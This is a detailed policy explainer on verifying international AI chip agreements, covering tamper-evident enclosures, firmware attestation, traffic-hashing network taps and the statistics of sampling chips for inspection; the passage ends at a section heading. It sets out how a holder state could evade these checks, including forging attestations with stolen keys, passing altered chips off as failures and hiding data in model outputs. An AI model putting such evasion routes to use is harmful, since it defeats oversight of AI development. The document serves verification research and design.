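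Enclosure size affects all of this. The table applies some of Petrie and Aarne's considerations to the 100,000 chips in the example. The third column shows how many enclosures the state would have to open to alter 2,048 chips, the number DeepSeek used to train V3.

| What the enclosure surrounds | Enclosures needed | Enclosures to open | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chip or its board | 100,000 | 2,048 | A chip-sized enclosure can go on early in the supply chain | The design has to fit each type of chip closely |
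| A tray of 4 chips | 25,000 | 512 | Trays have standard dimensions | Air or coolant has to pass through the wall |
| A rack of 72 chips | 1,389 | 29 | Quicker to design and install | More repairs, and more surface to protect |
| The whole building | 1 | 1 | The chips need no changes | Staff and equipment go in and out every day |

Enclosures can also be nested. A larger enclosure around a sealed chip makes it harder to position equipment such as an ion-beam machine.

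At the scale of a building, a security system serves as the enclosure. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes combining signed reports from the machines with access controls and tamper-evident cameras that third parties could use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring every data cable into and out of a data centre with 100,000 or more accelerators. The monitoring device records a hash of the traffic, a short code that the operator can later match only by producing the same data. This makes it hard to smuggle out the results of a secret training run, though it does not directly prevent the run. The method also depends on other people watching the building for hidden connections.

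### How well do enclosures withstand attack?

Petrie and Aarne report that attackers can apparently defeat some of the seals used during the Cold War. They still think that seals and round-the-clock video, both used to monitor nuclear material, would be fairly simple to adapt for data centres, because tampering with a large fraction of the accelerators would probably be hard to hide.

The main public standard for more advanced enclosures is FIPS 140, which the US uses for devices that hold cryptographic keys. From the third of its four levels upwards, a device must detect physical attacks and erase its secrets in response. Staat and colleagues give Amazon's key-management module as an example of level 3 physical security. IBM's 4767 coprocessor, which has a level 4 certificate, combines a mesh with voltage and temperature sensors.

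In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with a level 4 certificate, all from IBM or a company called Private Machines. HashiCorp's *Private Machines*, a page promoting products that work with HashiCorp's software, calls the ENFORCER SRX1 the first "cloud-ready" server to reach level 4. Petrie and Aarne know of no public break of these devices, although somebody broke an older IBM coprocessor.

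That record is weak evidence about what states can do. Manufacturers keep the details of their enclosures secret, so few outsiders can test them properly, and a state laboratory that had defeated an enclosure would have no reason to announce it. Petrie and Aarne conclude that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they find it difficult to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend on each additional device.

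The unknown cost of opening each enclosure matters a great deal. Opening 2,048 enclosures would cost about $20 million at $10,000 each, a small sum for a state that owns 100,000 accelerators, but about $2 billion at $1 million each.

The failure rate matters as much. Suppose again that each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, this time by leaving visible damage. If the state's laboratory tried to alter 2,048 chips in separate enclosures, it would leave visible damage on about 20 on average, and its chance of leaving none would be about one in a billion. If each enclosure held a rack of 72 chips, the laboratory would have to open only 29 enclosures and would have a 75 per cent chance of leaving no visible damage. Rack enclosures may well be quicker to deploy, but they lose much of the protection that comes from making the state repeat the work thousands of times.

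Small enclosures also help little if the method improves. If it failed only once in 10,000 attempts, the laboratory would have an 81 per cent chance of opening all 2,048 single-chip enclosures without spoiling any. The state could also report any spoiled chips as broken, so inspectors would have to examine failed equipment as carefully as equipment in use.

### Changes made before the seal goes on

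None of these designs can reveal a change made before the enclosure was closed, so Ansari worries more about the supply chain.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others of methods for checking how a chip was designed and made. The survey concludes that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Possible tampering includes malicious circuit designs bought from outside suppliers, changes to the chemical make-up of individual transistors, and swapping one piece of silicon for another during packaging. An update after delivery cannot correct any of these.

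The danger to the inspecting party is greatest if the holder state or one of its allies makes the chips, and it is also serious if the state has owned them for some time. Rivals might agree to enclose accelerators that are already running, but the state could alter some of them during the talks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore treats control of the supply chain as part of the task. Inspectors would need to locate chips at some initial point, for example by monitoring the factories, and track them from then on.

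Petrie and Aarne's proposals mainly concern the small processor that monitors each accelerator, since it is much simpler than the accelerator. Its designers could publish the whole design, and inspectors could scan randomly selected chips to see whether they match it. Another option is to buy three processors from different manufacturers, run the same instructions on all of them, and act on the answer that at least two give. A backdoor in one processor would then not be enough to falsify a result. Putting the monitoring processor on the same piece of silicon as the accelerator would make it harder to divert accelerators before the processor is installed, but it would also make the processor harder for outsiders to audit.

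Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues try to avoid the problem by designing a system in which the two sides never have to trust the same processor. For example, a passive splitter sends a copy of the light in an optical fibre to the operator, who can check what the monitoring device is reporting to the other side. The design therefore needs no trusted chips in the monitoring device. The accelerators could still contain hidden changes, but the results of any secret work would have to leave the building through cables that the device monitors.

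### Prototypes for AI servers

The published tests above used an envelope for a single circuit board, an old air-cooled server and simulated damage to particle patterns. Enclosures for current AI hardware are at an earlier stage of development. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge for on-chip governance.

TamperSec, which Jonathan Happel founded to build secure enclosures for AI hardware, is the company working most directly on the problem. In a job advertisement, it claims that its product prevents modifications to AI chips even at the scale of nanometres. The advertisement is for engineers to design sensor layers, networks of conductive tracks and shielding, and to test them under heat and electromagnetic interference. It gives no test results, so the claim is hard to assess. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues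 cite the product as an example of a tamper-proof enclosure for accelerators, but their source is Happel's 2026 description on the company's website.

Military work may be further along. The US Department of Defense's *Secure Edge/Internet of Things (SE IoT) Projects* (2025) describes a $4.8 million project, led by Northrop Grumman, to prototype a secure module around a commercial graphics processor, the same broad type of chip as most AI accelerators. The module is for soldiers in the field, so it has to survive capture by an enemy, but it doesn't have to share a rack and cooling with 71 others, as some AI accelerators in data centers do.

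Estimates of development time depend on whether the protection is built into new chips or added to existing ones. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that one version of the flexHEG design could probably be ready in less than two years, including design and testing, and that operators could then fit it to existing chips. *New funding round on hardware enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a call for proposals, favours retrofits and firmware updates, and asks for designs that could be in use within one to five years.

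Building the protection into new accelerators would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to change all the leading designs. Older chips would remain useful for advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after that, making the total 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers begin.

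## How can firmware tampering be recorded?

If engineers working for the state in the example find a flaw in the chips' firmware, they may be able to alter the counters over the data centre's own network without opening any enclosures. Inspectors would then find every physical seal intact, so evidence of the tampering would have to come from the chips' own records or from separate devices that record what goes in and out of the chips.

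Many AI chips already have part of what is needed to record firmware tampering. Scher and Thiergart note that these chips can sign data with a built-in key, but consider it unclear how well this would withstand an adversary.

### From power-on to a signed report

Most of these records depend on hashes, the short codes also used in the network monitoring described above. Changing one character of a program gives it a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to alter the official firmware without changing its hash.

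When an accelerator receives power, it first runs a small program that the manufacturer built permanently into the silicon. This program and its keys form the root of trust, which must be trusted because nothing else on the chip checks it. According to Ansari, the manufacturer fuses the keys into the chip on current accelerators. The chip then goes through four steps.

*Secure boot* is the signature check described earlier, in which the chip runs only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. This protects the chip but leaves little evidence of tampering, since an inspector might see only a chip that failed to start.

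*Measured boot* can record firmware tampering. Before each new piece of code runs, the code already running calculates the new code's hash and stores it where later code can't change it, so altered firmware can't hide its own hash. Security Boulevard's *Open Compute Project Unveils Caliptra, a Silicon Root-of-Trust* (2022) describes an industry design that works this way. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a network processor that keeps one hash for its hardware settings and first changeable firmware, and another for the firmware it runs afterwards, so a wrong hash would show roughly where the change was.

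*Rollback protection* stops a chip from running old firmware, which still has a valid signature even if it has a flaw the manufacturer has since fixed. The chip stores a minimum version number and rejects anything older. Caliptra keeps this number in a 128-bit field of fuses, which the chip can blow but not restore. Caliptra also has a fuse that turns the version check off, so an inspector would need to know whether the manufacturer had used it.

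*Attestation* reports the stored hashes to another party. The inspecting party sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs a report containing that number and the hashes. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists three checks on the report: whether the signature traces back to the manufacturer, whether the hashes match trusted reference values, and whether the random number is the one just sent. Without the last check, the state could send a report that the chip signed before anyone altered its firmware.

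| Step | How altered firmware would show up | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | The chip refuses to start it | Firmware signed with a stolen manufacturer's key |
| Measured boot | Its hash differs from the official one | Changes to the code in memory after it has loaded |
| Rollback protection | The chip refuses an outdated version | Flaws in the current version |
| Attestation | The report contains a wrong hash | Reports signed with a stolen device key |

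NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists separate results for the signature, the random number, the hashes, whether secure boot is on and whether the chip's debugging functions are enabled. A wrong hash can have an innocent cause, such as a memory repair that older drivers don't recognise.

The manufacturer usually supplies the reference values for this comparison, and anyone can look up NVIDIA's on a public server. But *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) argues that attestation shifts trust to the manufacturer and to whoever checks the reports. If the holder state makes its own chips, its rivals have little reason to trust the manufacturer. If it buys them from a rival, it may fear that the manufacturer will help fabricate a violation.

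### Records that outlast the tampering

An attestation report describes a chip at one moment. The state could load altered firmware the day after a check, train a model for 56 days, and reinstall the official firmware before the next check. The reports from both checks would look normal. The chip therefore needs a record of firmware changes that remains after the official firmware is reinstalled.

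The simplest record of firmware tampering is a counter that only goes up. Suppose each chip adds one to a counter whenever it starts. An inspector reads 41 in January and 44 in April, but the operator's maintenance records show only one restart. The operator then has two restarts to explain, though the counter doesn't show what the chip was running after them. The counter has to be in fuses or under the control of the root of trust, because altered firmware could change a counter kept by ordinary firmware.

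An append-only log can also show what code a chip has run. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so editing or deleting one entry changes every hash that follows. The chip only needs to protect the latest hash, so the log itself can be stored on an ordinary disk. If the chip logs the hash of each piece of code before running it, the hash of any altered firmware will remain in the log even after the state removes that firmware from the chip.

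Petrie and Aarne describe a version of this for training. Keys in the processors sign a record of the software the machine loads at the start, and a temporary key signs any code or data it loads later. They also discuss a proposal to store hashes of the chip's memory at random moments. In an audit, the developer would hand over the complete memory contents from those moments, along with the code and data that led from each to the next.

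The state might still try to restore an earlier version of the whole log, with its matching hash. The inspecting party can guard against this by regularly collecting the latest hash from each chip and rejecting any later log that doesn't include it.

This could be part of the "all OK" signal that Petrie and Aarne suggest each accelerator should send at frequent intervals. Inspectors investigate any chip that misses its signal, which limits how long a chip can be in a laboratory before anyone asks about it. Like attestation reports, each signal has to include something new, or the state could record a month of signals and replay them.

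A missing signal is weak evidence, however, because chips often fail. Cankaya and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3, in which 16,384 H100s had 419 interruptions in 54 days, or about one for every 50,000 hours of chip use. They calculate that at this rate a cluster of 200,000 accelerators would have about 96 unexpected failures a day. The 100,000 chips in the example would have about 48.

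If the state took five more chips a day and reported them as broken, the daily total would be 53, well within normal variation. It would need more than a year to collect 2,048 chips this way, and inspectors might notice the higher average before then. But a state that needs only a few chips could easily hide them among the genuine failures. Inspectors could at least use the missing signals to identify which chips to ask for.

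### False reports from a stolen key

The central weakness of these records, as with any attestation, is that anyone who extracts a chip's signing key can forge them. Suppose the state's laboratory copies the key from one accelerator. An ordinary computer can then answer in the chip's place while the accelerator runs altered firmware. When the inspecting party sends a random number, the computer adds the official hashes and signs the report, which passes all three checks. It can also send "all OK" signals on time, with whatever counter readings the state chooses. Nothing in the record distinguishes these reports from genuine ones.

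Physical attacks published in 2025 undermined attestation on current processors, and *Attestable Audit* (2026) warns that such attacks let people forge reports. It recommends that a neutral third party host the machines that produce important attestations, so that nobody with a reason to cheat has physical access to them. In a chip agreement, the state that holds the chips has physical access to them and a reason to cheat.

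The number of keys a state must steal to hide altered chips depends on what inspectors check. NVIDIA gives each component its own key, which should be available only to that component. If inspectors have a register that links every key to a particular chip, the state has to steal 2,048 keys to cover 2,048 altered chips. If they check only that some genuine chip signed each report, one stolen key could be enough for all of them. Once someone discovers a theft, the manufacturer can revoke the key's certificate, and reports signed with that key will then fail the check.

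Enclosures that erase their keys or show damage when someone interferes with them don't help if the attacker gets the signing key through software. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a processor flaw that let attackers forge attestations without touching the hardware. It also points out that a manufacturer working with a spy agency could issue valid attestations for a fake device, possibly without anyone noticing.

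For these reasons Cankaya does not rely on hardware keys as the only defence. This seems right for agreements between rival states, because a correct report from a chip is weak evidence that nothing has changed, at least while the holder state has the chip in its own building. An incorrect report is still useful evidence of a change.

### What current accelerators record

Existing accelerators lack much of what an inspector would want. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the H100 has no built-in sealed logging or hardware-level oversight. Anyone with sufficient control of the host computer, which manages the accelerator, can reset, forge or suppress its counters. If the computation counter in the example worked like this, the state could alter it without a laboratory. The firmware is also closed, so outsiders can't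 readily check what the official version does. The H100's protected mode, which supports attestation, is not claimed to withstand advanced physical attacks.

Newer products add more frequent checks. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring large numbers of accelerators, became generally available in May 2026 (Converge Digest, 2026). A small program that the operator installs on the host computers collects data such as power use, temperature and errors, and obtains signed firmware measurements from the accelerators. NVIDIA compares these measurements with its reference values, either daily or on demand, and returns a pass or a fail. This attestation works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but not on Hopper, the generation that includes the H100.

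A daily pass-or-fail result is close to the "all OK" signal that Petrie and Aarne suggest. But the service is for owners who want to find faults in their own equipment. In December 2025, NVIDIA said that customers choose whether to install the software, that it cannot change the chips' settings, and that its accelerators have no tracking hardware or kill switches. An agreement could require the holder state to run the service and share the results. The chips' signatures would protect the firmware measurements, but the figures for power use and activity would still pass through a computer that the state controls.

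Attestation also covers more of the data centre than before. NVIDIA supports it in recent switches and network cards, where altered firmware could otherwise go unnoticed. However, Intel explains that an accelerator's protected mode relies on a protected area of the host's main processor to establish trust in the accelerator, so a weakness in either can affect the other.

These features make it easier to find out which firmware a device is running. When NVIDIA announced them, it didn't mention a sealed log or a usage counter that the operator can't reset.

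An open design could reduce the need to trust the manufacturer. The CHIPS Alliance publishes the circuit designs and firmware for *Caliptra*, a root of trust that chip makers can build into processors and accelerators. Outsiders can examine the design, but they still have to verify that the installed chip matches it.

Monfared and colleagues try to do without trusted hardware. In their method, a challenger sends the accelerator a new puzzle that takes a known amount of computation, and times the answer. If the accelerator is busy with undisclosed work, the answer should arrive late. They tested puzzles that occupy different parts of the chip, including its memory and the circuits that do most of the computation in AI training. The delays give clues about how busy a chip is without depending on a secret key, but Monfared and colleagues present them as rough indicators and do not claim that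 they would withstand every adversary. A late answer also gives no direct evidence about the firmware.

### Recording traffic outside the chip

Another approach is to record what the chips send and receive, using equipment that the holder state doesn't control. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat this as a separate layer of verification from the security features inside chips. They think on-chip features could eventually give the most precise results, but insecure chips might have to be replaced first, whereas external devices could go on existing hardware. They expect states to be able to circumvent both kinds of verification until researchers make substantial progress on the open problems.

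Cankaya and colleagues propose monitoring a data centre's cables with a network tap. The tap sends the inspecting party only a hash for each group of data packets, while the holder state keeps the original data. Cryptographers call such a hash a commitment, because the state cannot later substitute different data without the hash failing to match.

A small example shows how this works. SHA-256 is a widely used hash function that produces codes of 64 characters.

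1. *Commitment.* At 2 p.m. on 3 March, a message leaves the data centre: "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". The tap calculates its hash, which begins d7a8fbb3, and sends the hash to the inspecting party. The inspecting party notes the time but does not see the message.
2. *Challenge.* In June, the inspecting party picks that hash at random and asks for the original message.
3. *Mismatch.* The state produces the same sentence with a full stop at the end. The hash of this version begins ef537f25, so it can't be the message that the tap recorded.

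In a real violation, the message might be part of a secretly trained model, while the accelerator's altered firmware reports that it was answering a customer's question. The state can invent a suitable answer, but its hash won't match. If the state says it has lost the data, it fails the challenge under Cankaya's system, which is reasonable if the state knows the rule in advance and can keep backups. If it hands over the real data, isolated computers inside the data centre repeat the declared computation to see whether it produces the recorded output, and check whether the agreement allows that computation. Stealing the accelerator's signing key doesn't help, because the key isn't used to compare the hashes.

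The commitment also lasts, so the inspecting party can choose a message months later or examine old data again with better software. The state therefore has to guess what future checks could find. Both sides receive the same hashes, which may help the inspecting party prove a mismatch to others. To prevent the state from dropping hashes on their way out, Cankaya suggests that taps could regularly sign a summary of everything they have sent.

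A mismatch proves that the state's account of its traffic is wrong, but it does not show whether anyone altered the firmware, or on which chip. If the hashes match but the repeated computation gives a different output, the evidence is weaker still, because the cause could be a technical fault or an error in the state's description of the work.

A match doesn't prove compliance either, because the state can hide information in ordinary answers to customers. AI models often have several acceptable next words, and a repeated computation may not give exactly the same result. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a state could use this small freedom to hide about 0.1 bits in each token, the unit of text that a model produces. If 200,000 accelerators each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the state could send out 40 megabits a second, enough for a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This assumes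 that every accelerator is working at full capacity and that the state controls all the answers. Making the computations exactly repeatable would remove most of this freedom, and Cankaya and colleagues cite recent software from DeepSeek as evidence that this is possible at scale.

Cankaya and colleagues have tested their design only in a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100,000. Other researchers have built equipment that cleans traffic at that speed. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

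To record a secret training run itself, and not only the data that enters or leaves the building, inspectors would need taps on the much faster links between accelerators. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (November 2026) describes taps that can keep up with this traffic as an open problem, and reports no known published design that commits to data in transit between accelerators.

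## How many chips must be inspected, and how many innocent ones will look tampered with?

A computer can check signed reports from all 100,000 chips every day, but somebody has to examine physical seals in person. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, expects one inspector to examine at least 1,000 chips a year, especially if the chips come to a central site. At 1,000 chips each, examining every chip yearly would take 100 inspectors in this one state. Random sampling can reduce that to one inspector if the state has altered enough chips and if a chip that fails the test is almost certainly an altered one, though the second condition is often harder to meet.

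### Sampling a large fleet

Suppose the state has altered 1,000 of its chips, or 1 per cent, and inspectors always recognise an altered chip when they see one. Each chip they pick at random has a 99 per cent chance of being untouched, so the chance that n chips are all untouched is 0.99ⁿ. This first falls below 5 per cent when n is 299, so inspecting 299 chips gives a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one altered chip.

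If v is the share of altered chips, the chance p of catching at least one in n random inspections is

p = 1 − (1 − v)ⁿ,

and the number of inspections needed for a given p is

n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − v).

Food inspectors use the same formula. The US Food Safety and Inspection Service's table *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020) gives the samples needed for a 95 per cent chance of detection as 300 (a rounded figure) if a violation affects 1 per cent of the population and 2,995 if it affects 0.1 per cent. Dividing 3 by v approximates these figures well. Raising the chance of catching a 1 per cent violation to 99 per cent takes only 459 samples.

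Inspectors will also miss some of the altered chips they examine. If their test detects only half of them, each random inspection has a 0.5 per cent chance of exposing an altered chip instead of 1 per cent, and the number of inspections needed rises from 299 to 598.

The figure of 598 assumes that each altered chip independently has an even chance of passing inspection. If there is instead an even chance that the state's laboratory has found a method that leaves no visible trace on any chip, inspectors would have at most a 50 per cent chance of detecting the tampering, however many chips they examined. A state that rehearses on replicas is likely to be closer to this second case, so 598 is an optimistic figure against a well-prepared opponent.

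### When the size of the fleet matters

The formula contains the share of altered chips but not the size of the fleet. The table shows that fleet size matters little if the share stays the same, but matters a lot if the state needs a fixed number of chips, here the 2,048 that DeepSeek used to train V3. All the figures are for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip. They assume that inspectors don't examine the same chip twice, which is why the middle row has 298 instead of the formula's 299.

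| Chips in the fleet | Inspections if 1 per cent are altered | Inspections if 2,048 are altered |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 294 | 14 |
| 100,000 | 298 | 145 |
| 1,000,000 | 299 | 1,461 |

The last column is more realistic, because a training run needs a certain amount of computation however many chips the state owns. A state with ten times as many chips can hide the same run by altering a tenth as large a share of them, so inspectors need a sample about ten times as large. If a state needs to alter only one chip out of 100,000, inspectors must examine 95,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

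Shavit's calculations for AI chips show the same pattern. In this proposal, the firmware of each chip saves a hash of part of the model in its memory at random moments, once every ten days on average. An inspector checks the serial number of a sampled chip, reads its log, and looks for signs that somebody has interfered with the logging. A chip that took part in a forbidden run should therefore give the state away through either its log or its damage. The number of chips to inspect in each round is

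s = log(1 − p) / log(1 − v × (1 − e^(−fm))) × m/T.

v is the share of the fleet that the run needs, f is the average number of hashes a chip saves per day, m is the number of days between rounds of inspection, and T is the length of the run in days. The term 1 − e^(−fm) is the chance that a chip in the run has saved at least one hash in m days, which is 95 per cent when f is 0.1 and m is 30. This term lowers the effective share in the same way as the test that missed half the altered chips. The final m/T divides the inspections among the rounds held during the run.

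DeepSeek's run came to about 115,000 chip-days. Shavit calculates that catching a run of that size on H100s, with a 90 per cent chance of doing so within 30 days of its end, would take 771 inspections a year in a fleet of 100,000 chips. In a fleet of 10 million it would take 77,200, almost exactly the same fraction of the fleet. In the smaller fleet, a run nearly 13 times as large would require only 60 inspections a year, while one the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, would require 24,300.

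A state might try to avoid detection by using fewer chips for longer. Shavit finds that this barely helps, because a longer run has to get through more rounds of inspection. Even if the run takes 100 times as long, the chance of detection falls by less than 5 per cent. Spreading the run over several companies helps the state more if inspectors audit only one of them, so Shavit proposes sampling all the companies' chips as a single fleet, worldwide if necessary. For 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching runs of around 10²⁵ operations would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. The world now has about twice that many frontier AI chips, which would roughly double the number of inspectors needed.

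### Choosing the chips

These formulas work only if altered chips are as likely as any others to be sampled. If inspectors always start with the racks near the entrance, the state will alter chips at the back. And if they sample a hall that the operator suggested, the results will apply only to that hall.

Drawing serial numbers at random solves this, but somebody has to produce the random numbers. *Unpredictable Sampling*, a page from the US standards agency NIST, raises the question of who should do it and how. The holder state could choose numbers that avoid its altered chips. If its rival chose them, the holder might suspect it of picking numbers that lead to a military cluster. One solution is for each side to pick a secret number and send the other a hash of it. Once both have the hashes, they reveal the numbers, add them together, and use the sum to draw serial numbers from the register.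 Neither side can change its number after seeing the other's, so the draw is fair as long as at least one of them chose at random.

The register must be final before the draw, and the inspection must follow soon after, or the state could swap or repair the chosen chips. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), IAEA inspectors previously had to give 24 hours' notice at declared nuclear sites, but states that accept the agency's Additional Protocol agree to two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances. As an alternative to site visits, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes naming chips by serial number and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to, for example, a nearby embassy. This saves inspectors travel, but seals could be damaged in transit.

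Inspectors then need to know that they have received the chip they asked for. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the conspirators showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers that they had already shipped, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. *Near-Term Verification Methods* suggests checking serial numbers first and then getting a signed attestation from the powered-on chip. A smuggler who had only copied the labels would fail the second check, but a state that had extracted the chip's key could pass it.

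### Lost and broken chips

A state can defeat random sampling more simply by claiming that any altered chips the inspectors choose are unavailable. In a sample of 299, inspectors can expect to draw about three of the state's 1,000 altered chips. If the state reports those three as broken, the inspectors examine 296 unaltered chips and find nothing wrong.

Whether the excuse is believable depends on how often chips break, and estimates vary widely. *Near-Term Verification Methods* cites a study of 1,056 accelerators at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month, with many cases going back to the vendor for repair. If each repair takes two weeks, a failure rate of 2 per cent a month means about 1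 per cent of the fleet is away at any time, so inspectors should expect about three missing chips in a sample of 299. At 0.45 per cent a year, even one missing chip would be unusual.

Inspectors can close this gap by counting an absent chip as a failure until the state produces it, and by counting chips sent for repair or scrap as part of the fleet. Aarne and Petrie propose that owners dispose of failed devices verifiably, such as by sending them to a trusted facility for destruction. They also want devices to log when they are switched off, so that owners have to explain the gaps. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likewise calls for verified decommissioning of chips that owners declare broken or obsolete, mainly to stop owners from secretly reselling them. Under a tampering agreement, inspectors should examine these chips before anyone destroys them, because destroying a chip also destroys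 any evidence of tampering.

Chips that disappear are harder to deal with. Shavit would have the inspecting party investigate if one owner loses a large number, but a state that needs 100 chips can make them disappear a few at a time. Existing records are also poor, so an inspecting party that relied on them would draw its sample from an incomplete list. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, public allegations of diverted or missing chips added up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Many of the allegations are unproven, but Epoch AI believes the true number smuggled into China is higher.

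### Why untouched chips fail the test

So far, the inspectors have never made the opposite mistake of flagging a chip that nobody touched. In practice they will, for reasons like these:

| Cause | What inspectors may see | What could help to rule out tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping | A cracked resin block or dented enclosure | A photograph taken on arrival |
| Ageing | A seal peeling off, a flat battery | The age of other seals that failed |
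| Heat | A shifted particle pattern, or an envelope that gives the wrong key | Temperature records for the rack |
| Repairs | An opened case, an unexplained restart | A log signed by both sides |
| Sensor faults | Erased keys | Alarms at the same moment elsewhere in the building |
| Software errors | A wrong hash, a missing signal | The same error on chips in other countries |

Operators of large fleets publish figures on some of these problems, but they count interruptions to computing, not alarms from seals. The earlier estimate of 48 failures a day for this fleet came from Meta's Llama 3 run, which *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) still uses as a benchmark for its own cluster of 504 chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports newer data from Meta, with 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers on about 32,000 chips.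 At eight chips to a server, the state in the example would see about 29 interruptions a day. Yet the same paper estimates a failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 chips, or 80 a day, so the expected number varies almost threefold even within one company.

The 678 interruptions on their list had many different causes. Faults in the chips' main memory account for 23 per cent and software bugs for 7 per cent. Cooling caused two interruptions, and a fault in a thermal connection or sensor caused one. Maintenance, reboots and operating system faults account for 119, and each of these could leave the operator with a restart to explain to an inspector. A firmware bug also stopped some storage drives from saving anything, so a tamper log on one of them could not have recorded new entries.

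*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,168 accelerators at the University of Illinois over 855 days. It traces some errors in the links between chips to faulty connectors or improper installation. One memory error went on for 17 days because nobody was monitoring it. The whole system went down eight times, once because a tornado disturbed the power supply. If the chips had been in enclosures that treat a loss of power as a break-in, all the enclosures might have erased their keys that day.

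Most hardware failures would not look like tampering, since a program can crash without cracking a seal, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a tamper sensor raises a false alarm. They better indicate how often technicians have a reason to restart, move or open a chip, and they show that accidents often come in groups. Petrie and Aarne want false positives in tamper detection to be rare. How rare they must be in a fleet of 100,000 has to be calculated.

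### What 190 flags mean

Suppose the inspecting party has a test that it can run on every chip, such as a signing request to each enclosure. The state has altered 100 chips. The test flags 90 per cent of altered chips and 0.1 per cent of untouched ones. (The 0.1 per cent is an assumption and not a measured rate.)

| | Altered | Untouched | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 100 | 190 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 99,800 | 99,810 |
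| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The test wrongly flags one untouched chip in a thousand, but there are 999 untouched chips for every altered one. If the inspecting party accused the state over one flagged chip picked at random, it would therefore be wrong 53 per cent of the time. Wrongful accusations that lead to penalties weaken the deterrent.

The total number of flags is much better evidence of tampering than a flag on any one chip. If nobody had tampered with anything, the inspectors would expect 100 flags. The standard deviation, which measures how much that number would vary by chance, is the square root of 100,000 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 10. A total of 190 is therefore about nine standard deviations above the expected number. If false alarms are independent and their rate is 0.1 per cent, the chance of so many flags in a fleet with no tampering is less than one in a trillion.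 The inspecting party can then be almost certain that somebody has altered some chips, but it still can't tell which ones.

If the inspecting party investigates only when it sees more than 130 flags, three standard deviations above the expected number, it will seldom investigate an innocent state. But a state that alters 30 chips will produce about 127 flags on average and will usually escape notice, while one that alters 2,048 will produce more than 1,900. Counting flags is therefore a good way to detect a large training run but a poor way to detect the theft of a model through one or two chips.

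False alarms also make the small samples calculated earlier less reliable. If 0.1 per cent of chips are altered, the formula gives a sample of 2,995, in which inspectors can expect about three false alarms and fewer than three true ones. Without any tampering they would still expect three false alarms, and could easily get five or six by chance. To tell the two situations apart by the number of flags, with a 5 per cent risk of error either way, they would have to examine about 20,000 chips, and they would still accuse one innocent state in 20. A sample of 2,995 is enough only if the inspectors can find out whether each flagged chip is really altered.

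### One bad batch of seals

The inference from 190 flags depends heavily on the false alarms being independent. Suppose nobody has tampered with any chips, but 5,000 of the seals come from a batch with badly mixed adhesive, and 2 per cent of these fail. The bad batch produces 100 flags and the other 95,000 seals produce 95. The total of 195 looks like the result of tampering, and the one-in-a-trillion calculation is worthless.

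Real hardware faults do cluster like this. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to just seven machines. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), on a language model trained with thousands of accelerators, reports that machines with past failures are more likely to fail again, even after repair. *SIGMA* (2025) reports frequent disruptions to large training jobs on newly introduced accelerators.

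Inspectors can look for a bad batch of seals by counting the flags in each batch. A batch of 5,000 seals is 5 per cent of the fleet and should produce about 5 of the 100 expected false alarms. If it produces 100, something is probably wrong with the seals. Inspectors can run the same check by rack, by delivery date and by the technician who fitted the seals. But tampering can also cluster in one batch, because a state may find it easiest to take all its chips from one hall, and that hall may have received all its seals in one delivery.

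The holder state may also discover the bad batch first, since it sees the seals every day. It could then alter chips from that batch, knowing that inspectors will blame the glue. Or it could make a batch look bad by turning off the cooling in one hall for a weekend. The inspecting party should therefore still investigate flags from a suspect batch. It should examine those chips more closely, replace the seals, and test spare seals from the same delivery that it has kept in its own custody. If the spares survive the same heat and handling, bad glue is a much less convincing explanation.

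Cui and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem because a single fault could produce a burst of identical messages in their error logs. They counted repeats from the same chip within five seconds as one error. Inspectors would need a similar rule for a rack of seals that all fail during the same power cut. But if they count the whole rack as one accident, a state can hide 72 altered chips by cutting the power.

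### Testing the flagged chips again
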